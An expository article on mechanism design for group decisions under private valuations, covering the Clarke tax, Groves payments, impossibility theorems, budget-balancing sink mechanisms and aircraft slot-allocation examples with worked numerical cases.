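# Auctions that settle a group on one shared outcome while keeping valuations private

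## One decision for a whole group: the problem and its terms

Some decisions bind everyone in a group, including members who wanted a different outcome. For example, a committee must choose one meeting time, and a town either builds a bridge or doesn't. Auctions for a joint outcome settle such decisions through bids and payments instead of debate or a show of hands. They belong to mechanism design, the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to a good collective choice. This is hard because a good choice depends on how much each member values each option, which only the members know and often have reasons to keep private.

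One example is several aircraft converging on a waypoint, a fixed point in the airspace, which they must pass one at a time with a safe gap between them. In the model from *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025), each aircraft has an estimated time of arrival. Changing speed to shift that time by x carries a penalty of kx², where k is the aircraft's urgency. Any order of arrival that preserves the gap is acceptable, so n aircraft may have up to n! orders to choose from, or 24 for four aircraft. They must agree on one, because two aircraft following different orders could reach the waypoint together. But each aircraft values the orders according to its own urgency and fuel state, and the radio system on which aircraft announce their positions and arrival times has no channel for one-to-one bargaining.

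Airlines keep the cost of delaying each of their flights confidential. *An Auction-Based Mechanism for a Privacy-Preserving Marketplace for ATFM Slots* (Schuetz, Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) describes delay costs that differ from flight to flight and seldom rise in a straight line. A short delay is usually harmless, but the cost jumps once the flight misses a target. When European airspace runs short of capacity, the Network Manager, which coordinates traffic across the continent, assigns slots first planned, first served, without taking these costs into account. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a European Union report on a project to let airlines trade slots, airlines' secrecy about their costs has hampered swaps between them in the past.

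### Agents, options and money

The general model has n agents, who may be people, firms, aircraft or computer programs, and a finite list of options. Exactly one option becomes the joint outcome, which applies to every agent. *A compensation election for binary social choice* (Oprea, Smith and Winn, 2007) describes the simplest case, a choice between a new rule and the status quo. Both options are common to everybody, but their value or cost differs from person to person. Agent i's private valuation, v_i(j), is what option j is worth to that agent, and nobody else knows it. When the options are burdens, it is easier to write costs, which are valuations with the sign reversed.

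A mechanism is the set of rules that turns the agents' messages or bids into an outcome and a set of transfers. A transfer is a payment in money, tokens or credits that an agent makes or receives. If option j wins and agent i receives the transfer t_i (a negative number when the agent pays), the agent's utility is

u_i = v_i(j) + t_i

Economists call preferences of this form quasilinear. The formula assumes that money is worth the same to an agent however much of it the agent has and whichever option wins. It also assumes that nobody else's private information changes what an option is worth to agent i. *Mechanism Design*, a dissertation chapter that introduces the field, gives an example where this second assumption fails. One bidder at an art auction may know that the painting is a forgery, and that information would change what the painting is worth to the other bidders.

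The model also takes the list of options as given, although somebody has to draw it up. In the waypoint case, a central coordinator computes the safe landing orders and the aircraft choose among them. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, build the list from the goals declared by software agents that want to rearrange a set of blocks in conflicting ways. They warn that different lists can lead to very different results. If the program that writes the list also picks the best arrangement, an agent can profit by declaring a false goal.

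Mechanisms are judged on properties such as efficiency, truthfulness and budget balance. An efficient mechanism chooses the option with the highest total value, or the lowest total cost, over all agents. A truthful mechanism makes honest reporting each agent's best strategy whatever the others do (a dominant strategy), so an agent need not guess what others will report. Some designers require only that honesty be the best strategy on average, given that everyone else is honest. A budget-balanced mechanism has transfers that sum to zero, so no money enters or leaves the group.

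The remaining property, voluntary participation, means that no agent ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. In the sale of a painting, a person who stays out keeps her money and goes without the painting. A joint outcome, however, also binds agents who stay out. An aircraft that ignores the auction must still take some place in the landing order, so the condition is undefined until someone specifies what happens to an agent who refuses to take part. Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1994), in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*, avoid this problem by considering only closed organisations such as businesses, whose employees have to attend the meeting at whatever hour wins. They note that in an open setting a person might avoid the meeting.

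### Two agents and two options

Im and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a small example. Two agents must choose between two options, which one can picture as two landing orders. The options cost the agents the following amounts.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total cost | 17 | 13 |

Option 2 is efficient, although agent 2 prefers option 1. Agent 1 saves 6 under option 2, while agent 2 saves only 2 under option 1.

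A vote ends in a tie, one ballot each. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the expected total cost is 15, when it could have been 13. Adding voters does not fix this. If a third agent joins with the same costs as agent 2, option 1 wins by two votes to one, even though the totals are now 24 for option 1 and 22 for option 2. A ballot records which option a voter prefers but not by how much, which is one of two complaints that Ephrati and Rosenschein make about ordinary voting procedures. The other is that voters can gain by misreporting. Majority rule over two options gives voters no reason to misreport. But according to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which *Mechanism Design* sets out, once there are three or more options and voters may hold any preferences at all, a deterministic voting rule under which every option can win either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a dishonest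 ballot. Money offers a way around the theorem, because agents who trade off options against payments no longer have arbitrary preferences.

Suppose the group asks both agents for their costs and picks the option with the lower total. Agent 2 can report 14 for option 2 instead of its true cost of 9. The reported totals are then 17 for option 1 and 18 for option 2, so option 1 wins. This lowers agent 2's cost by 2 and raises agent 1's by 6. If agent 1 suspects this, it can report 20 for option 1, and nothing stops either agent from reporting even higher costs.

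If agents must pay what they report, they are tempted to understate their valuations instead of exaggerating them. In the sealed bidding that Ephrati and Rosenschein discuss, each agent puts an amount on each option, the option with the largest sum wins, and the group collects the winning side's bids. Option 2 is worth 6 more to agent 1 than option 1, so an honest bid of 6 would leave it with no gain. A bid slightly above 2 would be enough to outweigh agent 2's honest bid of 2 for option 1, but agent 1 does not know that number. If it guesses low and bids 1.5, option 1 wins and the group gets the worse outcome. Most of the mechanisms in this field are designed to avoid both this understatement and the exaggeration that occurs when reports are free.

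If agent 1 pays agent 2 any amount between 2 and 6 in return for option 2, both do better than under option 1. With a payment of 4, for instance, agent 1's total cost is 8 instead of 10, and agent 2's is 5 instead of 7. No outsider has to add or remove money. Such a payment is hard to find when neither agent knows the other's costs, because agent 2 would like to claim that it needs nearly 6, and agent 1 that it can spare hardly more than 2.

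In Im and colleagues' version of the example, the agents trade an asset (carbon emission credits in the aircraft case). A unit of it is worth 0.8 to agent 1 and 1.2 to agent 2, and these values are also private. They matter because adding the agents' costs requires a common unit. Converted into units of the asset, the costs total about 18.3 for option 1 and 12.5 for option 2, so option 2 has the lower total both before and after conversion. With other numbers, the conversion could change which option has the lower total, and the efficient option would then depend on the unit.

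### Private from whom

Firms have several reasons to keep their valuations private. Gao and Tang (2025), in *Private From Whom?*, collect some from earlier work on auctions. A bid can show rivals how good a firm's technology is, and it can show the suppliers and unions the firm must bargain with next how much it can concede. For voters, Brandt and Sandholm, in *Decentralized Voting with Unconditional Privacy*, regard secrecy of the individual vote as a condition of free choice. The meaning of "without revealing valuations" depends on whom the valuations are hidden from.

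Keeping valuations private can mean that the other agents do not learn an agent's valuation. Airlines that compete for the same passengers worry about rivals learning their valuations, and sealed envelopes largely prevent this.

Keeping a valuation private can also mean that whoever runs the procedure does not learn it. Sealed envelopes don't achieve this, because the auctioneer opens them all. A seller who holds regular auctions can use last month's bids to set next month's minimum price. Lorünser, Schütz and Gringinger, who worked on the European slot-trading project, wanted to keep flight costs secret from both competing airlines and the provider of the trading platform. The waypoint model is less strict on this point than it looks. Its coordinator draws up the landing orders by minimising delay costs weighted by each aircraft's urgency, which seems to require knowing the urgencies.

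Keeping bidders' information secret from the auctioneer can conflict with keeping it secret from other bidders. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays its own bid, a losing bidder learns only that someone else valued the item more, but the auctioneer sees every bid. In a descending auction, the auctioneer lowers the price until somebody accepts. The auctioneer never learns the exact losing bids, but every loser learns the winner's bid from the final price. Gao and Tang prove that this conflict arises for a wide class of decision rules, covering choices of a joint outcome as well as sales. If the auctioneer talks to one bidder at a time and uses neither cryptography nor a trusted go-between, then either the auctioneer learns something about a bidder that the decision did not require, or that bidder learns more about the others than the outcome itself reveals.

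Finally, the phrase can mean that nobody can work out the valuation from the transcript, which is everything an observer sees while the mechanism runs: bids, choices, outcome and payments. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) gives the example of an election between two candidates, where it matters for privacy whether the officials announce the tally or only the winner. Payments can reveal even more. Under the Clarke tax, an agent pays the loss that its report causes the others by changing the outcome. In the two-agent example, agent 1's report moves the choice from option 1 to option 2, which costs agent 2 an extra 9 − 7 = 2, so agent 1 pays 2. Anyone who sees that payment knows exactly how strongly agent 2 prefers option 1, even if the two reports are encrypted.

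Privacy claims in this literature often cover only what agents have to state. Im and colleagues call their auction privacy-preserving because agents broadcast their current choices and never announce a cost. This is accurate, but the choices themselves reveal information about costs. If agent 1 opens with option 2, a listener who knows that agents in this auction always name the option that currently pays them best learns that option 2 is the cheaper one for agent 1. Later choices may reveal more.

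### From the Clarke tax to the trading auction

Early work on this problem concerned public goods, such as flood defences, which a whole community shares once anyone has paid for them. People understate how much they want such a good when their share of the bill depends on what they say. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, proposed a charge, now called the Clarke tax, under which each person does best by answering honestly. Smith (1977), in *The Principle of Unanimity and Voluntary Consent in Social Choice*, tested a bidding procedure in which groups of six voters bid privately over three proposals, under a rule that required unanimity and let the winners compensate the losers. In 1991 Ephrati and Rosenschein brought the Clarke tax into artificial intelligence as a way for software agents to choose a common course of action with less negotiation. Their follow-up, *Distributed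 consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* (1993), lists among the tax's drawbacks that agents "can maintain no privacy regarding their preferences" and that the scheme needs a central agent to count the votes. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996), in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems*, looked for ways to reach agreement with less than full information about preferences. In the trading auction for consensus (TACo), which Im and colleagues published in 2025, agents do not report their valuations. They take turns naming an option and pledging units of a tradable asset in its support until they settle on one. Im and colleagues present TACo as a bridge between auctions, which mostly divide resources, and the problem of choosing a single outcome. They assume that each agent follows a stepwise best response, picking what pays best at the current offers, and they do not consider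 agents who plan ahead or draw conclusions from the others' earlier moves.

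## Proofs about truthful payments and their cost

The Clarke tax charges each agent for the loss its report causes the others. To state it exactly, let r_j(x) be the value that agent j reports for option x, which may differ from the true valuation v_j(x). The mechanism picks the option x* with the highest sum of reports. It then leaves agent i out, adds up the remaining reports again and finds the option x_−i that would have won. Agent i's tax is

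T_i = Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x_−i) − Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x*)

The tax is never negative, because x_−i is the best option for the others as a group. It is zero whenever the outcome would have been the same without agent i.

### Why honesty pays

Agent i ends up with v_i(x*) − T_i, which one can rearrange as

[v_i(x*) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x*)] − Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x_−i)

The last sum does not depend on agent i's report, so agent i can affect only the bracket. The bracket is the total value of the winning option, counting agent i's true valuation and everybody else's reports. The mechanism picks the option with the highest total of reports, so reporting its true valuation makes agent i's bracket as large as possible. No other report does better, whether or not the other agents are honest. Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979) describes the payment as making the individual's objective coincide with the group's.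 According to Holmström, Clarke had proved the result for valuations that a single number can describe, and Groves and Loeb then proved it in general.

In the two-agent example, option 1 costs the agents 10 and 7, and option 2 costs them 4 and 9. Option 2 wins and agent 1 pays a tax of 2, so its total cost is 6 instead of 10. Agent 2 pays nothing because option 2 would win without it. Agent 2 could make option 1 win by exaggerating its preference, but it would save only 2 and owe a tax of 6, the amount agent 1 loses. Agent 1 can't gain by understating its preference for option 2 either. Its tax depends on agent 2's report, so a lower claim either leaves the tax at 2 or makes option 1 win, which is worse for agent 1.

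The same calculation works for longer lists. Ephrati and colleagues use it to schedule a meeting for three people, who express their preferences in "convenience points" issued by the scheduling system.

| | Morning | Midday | Evening | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| User 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| User 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

User 3 likes mornings best and could hide that it values midday at 4 points. Morning would then win, but user 3 would owe 5 points, because the other two would have chosen evening without it. Its net gain would fall from 3 points to 2.

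The proof holds only for a fixed list of options, so the meeting scheduler has to see everybody's calendar. Otherwise, a user might profit by hiding a free hour. Ephrati and colleagues also describe a more private version, in which users declare their own free hours and prove that they are busy by showing receipts signed by the system. In this version, honesty about free hours is a user's best choice only if the other users are honest too, which is a weaker guarantee than the proof gives for a fixed list.

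### Why the money has to leave the group

Suppose agent 2 receives the 2 that agent 1 pays, as compensation. Agent 2 can then claim costs of 7 and 12 instead of 7 and 9. Option 2 still wins, with a total cost of 16 against 17, but the tax rises to 12 − 7 = 5. Agent 2's cost net of the payment is 4 instead of 7. If it knew agent 1's costs, it would claim just under 13 for option 2 and collect nearly 6. It doesn't know them, so it has to guess how much to claim, and if it claims too much, the wrong option wins. Returning the money to agent 1 would cancel the tax.

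Sharing the tax revenue can also change the outcome. In Ephrati and Rosenschein's blocks example, honest reports by three software agents lead to an arrangement that agent 1 values at 1, and nobody owes any tax. If the agents split the tax revenue equally, agent 1 can misreport so that a different arrangement wins and the other two pay 2 each. Agent 1 values the new arrangement at 0, but its third of the 4 collected is worth more than the 1 it gives up.

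The Clarke tax selects the efficient option but wastes the money it collects. In the two-agent example, the total cost including the lost tax is 13 + 2 = 15, the same as the average cost of a coin toss between the options. If agent 2's true costs were 7 and 12, the total would be 16 + 5 = 21, compared with an average of 16.5 for the coin toss. When two agents disagree over two options, the tax equals the strength of the weaker preference, so the pair does better than with a coin toss only if one agent cares more than three times as much as the other. The waste is usually smaller in larger groups because, as Ephrati and Rosenschein note, a single agent is less likely to change the decision.

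### Without money: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule would avoid the waste, but by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when there are three or more options, the only truthful rules that don't use chance are dictatorships. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard derived his version from a more general theorem about games.

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a short proof that starts by showing that a winner must keep winning if voters rearrange their ballots without moving any option above it. Suppose one voter's rearrangement changed the winner from x to y. If the voter ranks x above y on both ballots, then a voter whose honest opinion is the new ballot would do better by submitting the old one. If the voter ranks y above x on the old ballot, then a voter whose honest opinion is the old ballot would do better by submitting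 the new one. Since every option wins under some set of ballots, it also follows that an option wins if everybody ranks it first.

When all voters rank x first and y last, x wins. If y moves to the top of one ballot after another, it must win once it tops them all, so at some voter the winner changes from x to y. Reny then rearranges the ballots so that this voter ranks x first, everyone else ranks x last, and all voters rank a third option z above y. He shows that the winner must be x or y. It can't be y, because then y would still have to win after z moved to the top of every ballot, when z must win. So x wins although all but one voter put it last. The same argument shows that every option has a voter who can impose it. This must be the same voter for every option, because two voters can't impose different options at once.

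The argument needs a third option, z, so it does not apply to majority rule between two options. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem. Randomisation helps only a little. According to *Mechanism Design*, Gibbard later showed that a truthful randomised rule must be a lottery over rules in which either only one voter affects the outcome or only two options can win. One example is drawing a ballot at random and following it.

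### With money: the Groves family

Payments allow truthful rules that take everyone into account, but they leave the designer little freedom. In the proof that honesty pays, the last sum mattered only because agent i couldn't influence it. Any other quantity that doesn't depend on agent i's report would do as well. This gives the Groves family of transfers,

t_i = Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x*) + h_i(the others' reports)

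where h_i can be any function. The Clarke tax is the member with h_i = −Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x_−i). Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that no other payments make a mechanism both truthful and efficient.

The two-agent example shows why. Suppose agent 2 reports that option 2 is worth 2 less to it than option 1. Agent 1's report can affect its transfer only by changing which option wins. Otherwise, among reports that lead to the same option, agent 1 would always choose the one with the best transfer. Agent 1 therefore faces a fixed price for switching from option 1 to option 2. Efficiency requires the switch whenever agent 1 gains more than 2 from it, so the price must be exactly 2. At a price of 3, an agent 1 with a gain of 2.5 would understate its gain to avoid the switch, and at a price of 1, an agent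 1 with a gain of 1.5 would overstate its gain to get it.

The argument works only if agents' gains could lie close to 2. If agent 1's gain could only be 0 or 6, any price in between would work. Laffont and Green's proof allowed agents to hold practically any valuations. Holmström showed that narrowing this range usually doesn't permit other payments. The Groves family remains the only possibility as long as a smooth path of permitted valuations connects any two of them. This is true, for example, of any set that contains all the weighted averages of its members. Holmström called the result negative because Groves transfers need not sum to zero.

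In general they can't sum to zero, a result known as the Green–Laffont impossibility theorem. For two agents and two options, the proof takes four cases. Let a be the amount by which agent 1 prefers option 2, and b the amount by which agent 2 prefers option 1. If option 2 wins, agent 1 must pay b, and if option 1 wins, agent 2 must pay a. Apart from that, the mechanism can give agent 1 any sum H(b) and agent 2 any sum K(a), because neither depends on the recipient's own report. The tax collected is always the smaller of a and b, so a balanced budget requires

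K(a) + H(b) = the smaller of a and b

Let a be 6 or 1, and b be 2 or 5. The equation gives K(6) + H(2) = 2 and K(1) + H(5) = 1, which add up to 3. It also gives K(6) + H(5) = 5 and K(1) + H(2) = 1, which add up to 6. Both totals equal K(6) + K(1) + H(2) + H(5), so no functions K and H satisfy all four equations.

Truthful mechanisms often fail to balance the budget. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, proved that in a broad class of problems they miss the optimum "virtually everywhere". Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended this to economies in which people trade goods, provided that the mechanism is continuous and the participants don't divide into groups with no conflicting interests. The problem is milder when there are only a few options. If both agents in the example preferred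 the same option, neither would change the outcome and the Clarke tax would collect nothing. But agents need a mechanism when they disagree, and that is when the waste appears.

### Balancing the budget on average beliefs

One way around this is to require less than dominant strategies. The scheme of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, which Arrow also proposed, charges each agent the expected loss that its report causes the others, instead of the actual loss. Suppose everyone believes that agent 2 prefers option 1 by either 2 or 5, with equal probability. Agent 1 pays nothing if its stated gain from option 2 is below 2, because option 2 never wins. It pays 1 if the gain is between 2 and 5, because option 2 wins half the time and agent 2 loses 2 when it does. If the gain is above 5, option 2 always wins and agent 1 pays the average of 2 and 5, which is 3.5.

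In the example, agent 1 pays 3.5, and agent 2 can keep the money. The amount depends on agent 1's report and the shared beliefs, so agent 2 can't increase it by exaggerating. Agent 2 pays agent 1 an amount calculated the same way from agent 2's report, and the transfers add up to zero.

Agents must share the beliefs behind these prices and be unable to get better information. Suppose agent 1's gain is really 3 and it learns that agent 2's preference is 5. An honest report now makes agent 1 pay 1 and gets it nothing, since option 1 wins, so it does better to claim that it doesn't care. Agents who hide their valuations may also be reluctant to give the designer an accurate probability distribution over them. Requiring voluntary participation as well can bring the impossibility back.

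### Ignoring one agent

Another approach keeps honesty a dominant strategy but gives up some efficiency. Before anyone reports, the group chooses one agent whose valuation it will ignore. It then runs the Clarke tax on the others and pays the proceeds to the ignored agent. This payment gives that agent no reason to lie, because its report cannot change the amount. Faltings called such agents an excluded coalition, and Nath and Sandholm (2016) call a single one a sink in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*.

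In the meeting example, ignoring user 1 still leads to a midday meeting, worth 8 points in total, and user 1 receives the 3 points that user 2 pays. Ignoring user 2 leads to a morning meeting worth 7, and ignoring user 3 leads to an evening meeting worth 5. If the group draws the sink, the user to ignore, at random, the average is about 6.7. The full Clarke tax chooses the best time, but if the 4 points of tax are a real loss, only 4 of the 8 points are left. Ignoring a user is therefore better here even in the worst case, which leaves 5. With two agents, the method amounts to letting one of them decide, and in the original example its average cost is 15, the same as for the coin toss.

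Nath and Sandholm proved that a deterministic mechanism needs a sink to be both truthful and budget-balanced. They assume that valuations can lie anywhere in an interval of width M and that the mechanism doesn't favour particular options. A truthful mechanism must then choose the option with the highest weighted sum of valuations, where each agent has a fixed weight. (Ephrati and colleagues mention using such weights to give managers more say in the timing of a meeting, and they adjust the tax to keep honesty dominant.) Nath and Sandholm then show that if every weight is above zero, the payments fail to balance for some set of valuations, so a budget-balanced mechanism must give at least one agent a weight of zero.

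The efficiency loss can be as high as M when the ignored agent cares as much as possible and the others are almost indifferent but lean the other way. Nath and Sandholm prove that no mechanism of this kind has a smaller worst-case loss, and that ignoring one agent while weighting the rest equally achieves this minimum. Since M doesn't grow with the group, the worst-case loss per agent is M/n. A hundred people deciding on a film can together lose at most one person's full range of enjoyment. Nath and Sandholm also asked whether wasting some money and losing some efficiency might be better than losing only efficiency. When valuations have no upper limit, the combined loss per agent still can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/n.

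With two options, drawing the sink at random roughly halves the worst-case expected loss. When there are more options than agents, as with four aircraft and 24 landing orders, it doesn't improve the worst case. If the sink is instead an agent whose report couldn't have changed the outcome, agents may misreport in order to be chosen and collect the money. Nath and Sandholm fixed this by drawing a default sink in advance, but the fixed version performed no better than simply drawing one at random.

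Other randomised mechanisms may do better than a random sink, which loses up to M/2 on average with two agents and two options. For that case, Nath and Sandholm computed a lower bound of a little over M/5 on the loss of any truthful and balanced mechanism. They left open how much of that gap another mechanism could close.

Worst cases may also be uncommon. Nath and Sandholm drew groups of 10 to 210 people from databases of film and joke ratings and used a random sink mechanism to choose for them. The average loss was about five times smaller than the theoretical worst case for groups of 10, and almost a hundred times smaller for groups of 210. However, the ratings were a stand-in for money, and Nath and Sandholm filled in missing ones by drawing at random from other users' ratings of the same item. Results could be quite different for a real group with two strongly opposed camps.

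### Partial refunds and outside recipients

Cavallo's refunds, published in 2006, return part of the tax where possible while keeping full efficiency. As *Mechanism Design* explains, the mechanism works out, for each agent, how much tax the group would be certain to pay whatever that agent reported. It can then give the agent a share of that amount, normally 1/n, without affecting its incentives. In a sale where three people bid 10, 8 and 5, the winner pays the second-highest bid, 8. Each person gets back a third of the second-highest bid among the other two, which is 5/3 for each of the top two bidders and 8/3 for the lowest. The refunds total 6, so only 2 of the 8 leave the group.

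Refunds based on the tax that is guaranteed whatever an agent reports work badly for a joint outcome. Suppose all agents have the same range of possible valuations. Whatever the others report, agent i could have backed the option they already favour as strongly as possible. Nobody's report would then change the outcome, so nobody would pay. The guaranteed tax is therefore zero, and so is agent i's refund. In a sale, the rules assume that a bidder gets no value from an item that goes to someone else, which keeps the guaranteed tax from disappearing. Cavallo's refunds show that, in sales, other members of the Groves family can take less money than the Clarke tax, contrary to what Ephrati and colleagues wrote in 1994.

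Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed dividing a society of software agents into groups whose members have related or conflicting goals, and giving the tax to agents outside the voting group. An agent without money could pay by working towards the recipient's goals later, which requires records of who owes what. Ephrati and Rosenschein hadn't settled how to enforce such debts, or how to stop an agent from joining one group after another to avoid paying.

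Their own example shows that the more conflicts of interest the designer accounts for, the harder it is to find a disinterested outsider to receive the tax. Six agents want to move blocks around. Grouping them by whether their goals mention the same blocks gives three groups. Grouping them by whether their plans share any moves gives two, one of which has a single member. Once the timing of moves also counts, all six belong to one group and nobody is left to receive the tax.

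The meeting scheduler solves the problem by destroying the points and issuing new ones to everybody equally at regular intervals. The number a user receives doesn't depend on its votes, so reissuing points doesn't change its incentive to vote honestly. The scheduler can create points freely, and their only use is in later decisions. Some loss remains because a user can't declare a value higher than the number of points it holds. After the midday meeting, user 3 has 6 points left and can no longer declare a value of 7 for a morning.

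The tax also doesn't pay for the chosen option. If a town builds the bridge, somebody has to cover its cost, and according to Ephrati and Rosenschein, each person's share must be fixed before anyone reports a valuation. Otherwise people would again have a reason to understate how much they value the bridge.

### Two agents who cooperate

The proof of honesty considers one agent changing its report at a time. In the earlier example where a third agent has the same costs as agent 2, option 2 wins with a total cost of 22, against 24 for option 1. Agents 2 and 3 would each save 2 under option 1, so agent 1 pays their combined loss of 4. If agent 2 alone overstated its cost for option 2 as 17, option 1 would win, but agent 2 would owe 4 to save 2.

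Now let agents 2 and 3 both claim 17. The reported totals are 24 and 38, and option 1 wins. Without agent 2, option 1 would still win because of agent 3's false report, so agent 2 owes nothing, and the same is true of agent 3. Both get the option they want for free, agent 1's cost rises from 8 (including its tax) to 10, and the group gets the less efficient option. No member of the Groves family prevents such collusion in general, even if only one pair of agents can cooperate. Ephrati and Rosenschein listed collusion as an unsolved problem for automated agents.

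Private reports make such a pact harder to keep. If agent 3 claims 17 as agreed, agent 2 can report honestly and still get option 1 without paying, and agent 3 then owes the tax of 4. Agent 2 gains nothing by breaking the agreement, but nothing forces it to comply, so agent 3 takes a risk by relying on it. If the mechanism published everyone's reports, the partners could check on each other.

### When one agent knows another's costs

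Truthful reporting also fails when one agent's information affects another's valuation, as with the forged painting. Suppose that agent 1's radar shows a storm that agent 2 can't see. The storm would raise agent 2's cost for option 2 from 9 to 14 and leave agent 1's costs unchanged. Option 1 is then efficient, with a total cost of 17 against 18 for option 2. If agent 1 reports the storm, option 1 wins and agent 1's cost is 10. If it doesn't, agent 2 honestly reports 9, option 2 wins, and agent 1's cost is 4 plus a tax of 2, for a total of 6, so agent 1 keeps quiet.

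Better payments can't fix this. Agent 1's own costs are the same with or without the storm, so it ranks every combination of outcome and payment the same way in both cases. A mechanism can get it to act differently only by offering two combinations that it values equally. For instance, if agent 1 gains 6 from option 2, paying it 6 more under option 1 than under option 2 removes its reason to hide the storm. But that gain is also private. With the same payments, an agent that gains 5.9 would report a storm in clear weather to collect the money, and one that gains 6.1 would hide a real storm. When only agent 1 knows its gain and the weather, and the gain can take any value in a range, the choice can't depend on the storm as efficiency requires, except by coincidence.

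## Proofs about dividing resources and about choosing one outcome

An auction of one painting among three bidders also chooses a single outcome, because exactly one of three possible results happens. The distinction that Im and colleagues draw between dividing resources by auction and choosing a single outcome is therefore too sharp if taken literally.

| | Bidder 1 wins | Bidder 2 wins | Bidder 3 wins |
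|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Bidder 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The Clarke tax picks the first option. Without bidder 1, the painting would go to bidder 2, so the others lose 8 in value because of bidder 1, who pays that amount. Bidders 2 and 3 pay nothing because they don't change the outcome. This is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects* (Buchfuhrer, 2011) describes the Clarke tax as the general form of that auction.

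The painting is a special case because of the zeros in the table. Only one bidder values each option, so each bidder needs to report only one number. When aircraft choose a landing order, each of the 24 orders has some value or cost for every aircraft, and several aircraft may favour the same order.

### Common prices and personal prices

Most markets sell more than one unit of a good, and there the difference between dividing resources and choosing one outcome appears in the prices. Suppose household 1 values a first sack of coal at 12, a second at 8 and a third at 3, while household 2 values them at 6, 4 and 1. If coal costs 5 a sack, household 1 buys two sacks and household 2 buys one. They face the same price but choose different quantities, and the seller doesn't need to know what coal is worth to either of them. Household 2 gains nothing by pretending to care less about coal, because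 it would only get less of it.

Now suppose the good is street lamps that light both houses. Each lamp costs 10, and the households value lamps as they valued coal. The first lamp is worth 18 to the two households together, the second 12 and the third 4, so they should install two. If each pays 5 per lamp, household 1 wants two lamps but household 2 wants only one. They both want two only if household 1 pays between 6 and 8 per lamp and household 2 pays the rest. Economists call such personal prices Lindahl prices, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. The prices have to differ because both households get the same number of lamps, whereas they could buy different amounts of coal at the same price.

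Whoever sets a household's personal price has to know what the lamps are worth to that household, and the household gains by understating it. Suppose the price is always halfway between the limits that the reports imply. If both households are honest, household 1 pays 7 per lamp and gains 6, and household 2 pays 3 per lamp and gains 4. If household 2 claims that the second lamp is worth only 2.5 to it, the households still install two lamps, but household 2's price falls to 2.25 and its gain rises to 5.5. Household 1 can likewise raise its gain to 7 by claiming that the second lamp is worth 7 instead of 8.

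If both households understate, the second lamp appears to be worth 9.5, which is less than it costs, so they install only one. Their gains are then 4.75 and 3.25, and each would have done better if both had been honest. This is called free riding, because each household tries to get the other to pay.

The same is true of a choice from a list. In the two-agent example, agent 1 prefers option 2 by 6, and agent 2 prefers option 1 by 2. No common charge on option 2 makes both agents favour it, because agent 1 accepts any charge below 6 and agent 2 must be paid more than 2. A payment of 4 from agent 1 to agent 2 is a personal price of 4 for agent 1 and −4 for agent 2.

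When several agents back the same option, an auction can choose a poor outcome even if the agents know each other's valuations. Lucier, Singer and colleagues (2016), in *Equilibrium in Combinatorial Public Projects*, study sealed bidding in which the option with the highest total bid wins and each agent pays what it bid on that option. In their five-agent example, four agents value option A at 4 and option B at 1, and the fifth values only option C, at 4. Option A is worth 16 in total. But if the first four each bid 1 on B and nothing on A, and the fifth bids 4 on C, then B and C tie. If the tie goes to B, the group gets an option worth 4 in total. None of the four can gain by changing its bids while the others keep theirs, because making A win would require bidding its full valuation of 4.

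In an auction of a painting, the bidder who values it most can always win with its own bid. Here, the four agents have to change their bids together, and the loss if they don't can grow in proportion to the size of the group. Lucier and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when one option is to be chosen and the agents bid in turn, seeing all earlier bids. However, the proof assumes that everyone plans ahead and knows everyone else's valuations, which is impossible when valuations are private.

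### What happens as the group grows

In a market for private goods, hidden valuations cause less inefficiency as more traders join. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, analyse a double auction, in which buyers and sellers submit bids and offers and a single price balances the two sides. Traders misstate their valuations to move the price in their favour, so some worthwhile trades don't happen. With m buyers and m sellers whose valuations are independent, each trader misreports by an amount at most proportional to 1/m, and the resulting inefficiency is at most proportional to 1/m².

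In a large market, one trader's bid rarely sets the price, so shading it by much isn't worth the risk of missing a good trade. A trader who shades by 1/m misses only trades worth less than about 1/m to that trader, and only about one trade in m is that close to the margin. Multiplying the two gives the square. Even a price fixed in advance does well in a large enough market. Another version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* puts the inefficiency of a fixed price at the order of 1/√m.

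The opposite happens with a project that needs everyone's consent. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that has a different, possibly negative, value to each member of a group, where these values are private and independent of one another. They prove that as the group grows, the probability of an efficient yes falls to zero. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient decision.

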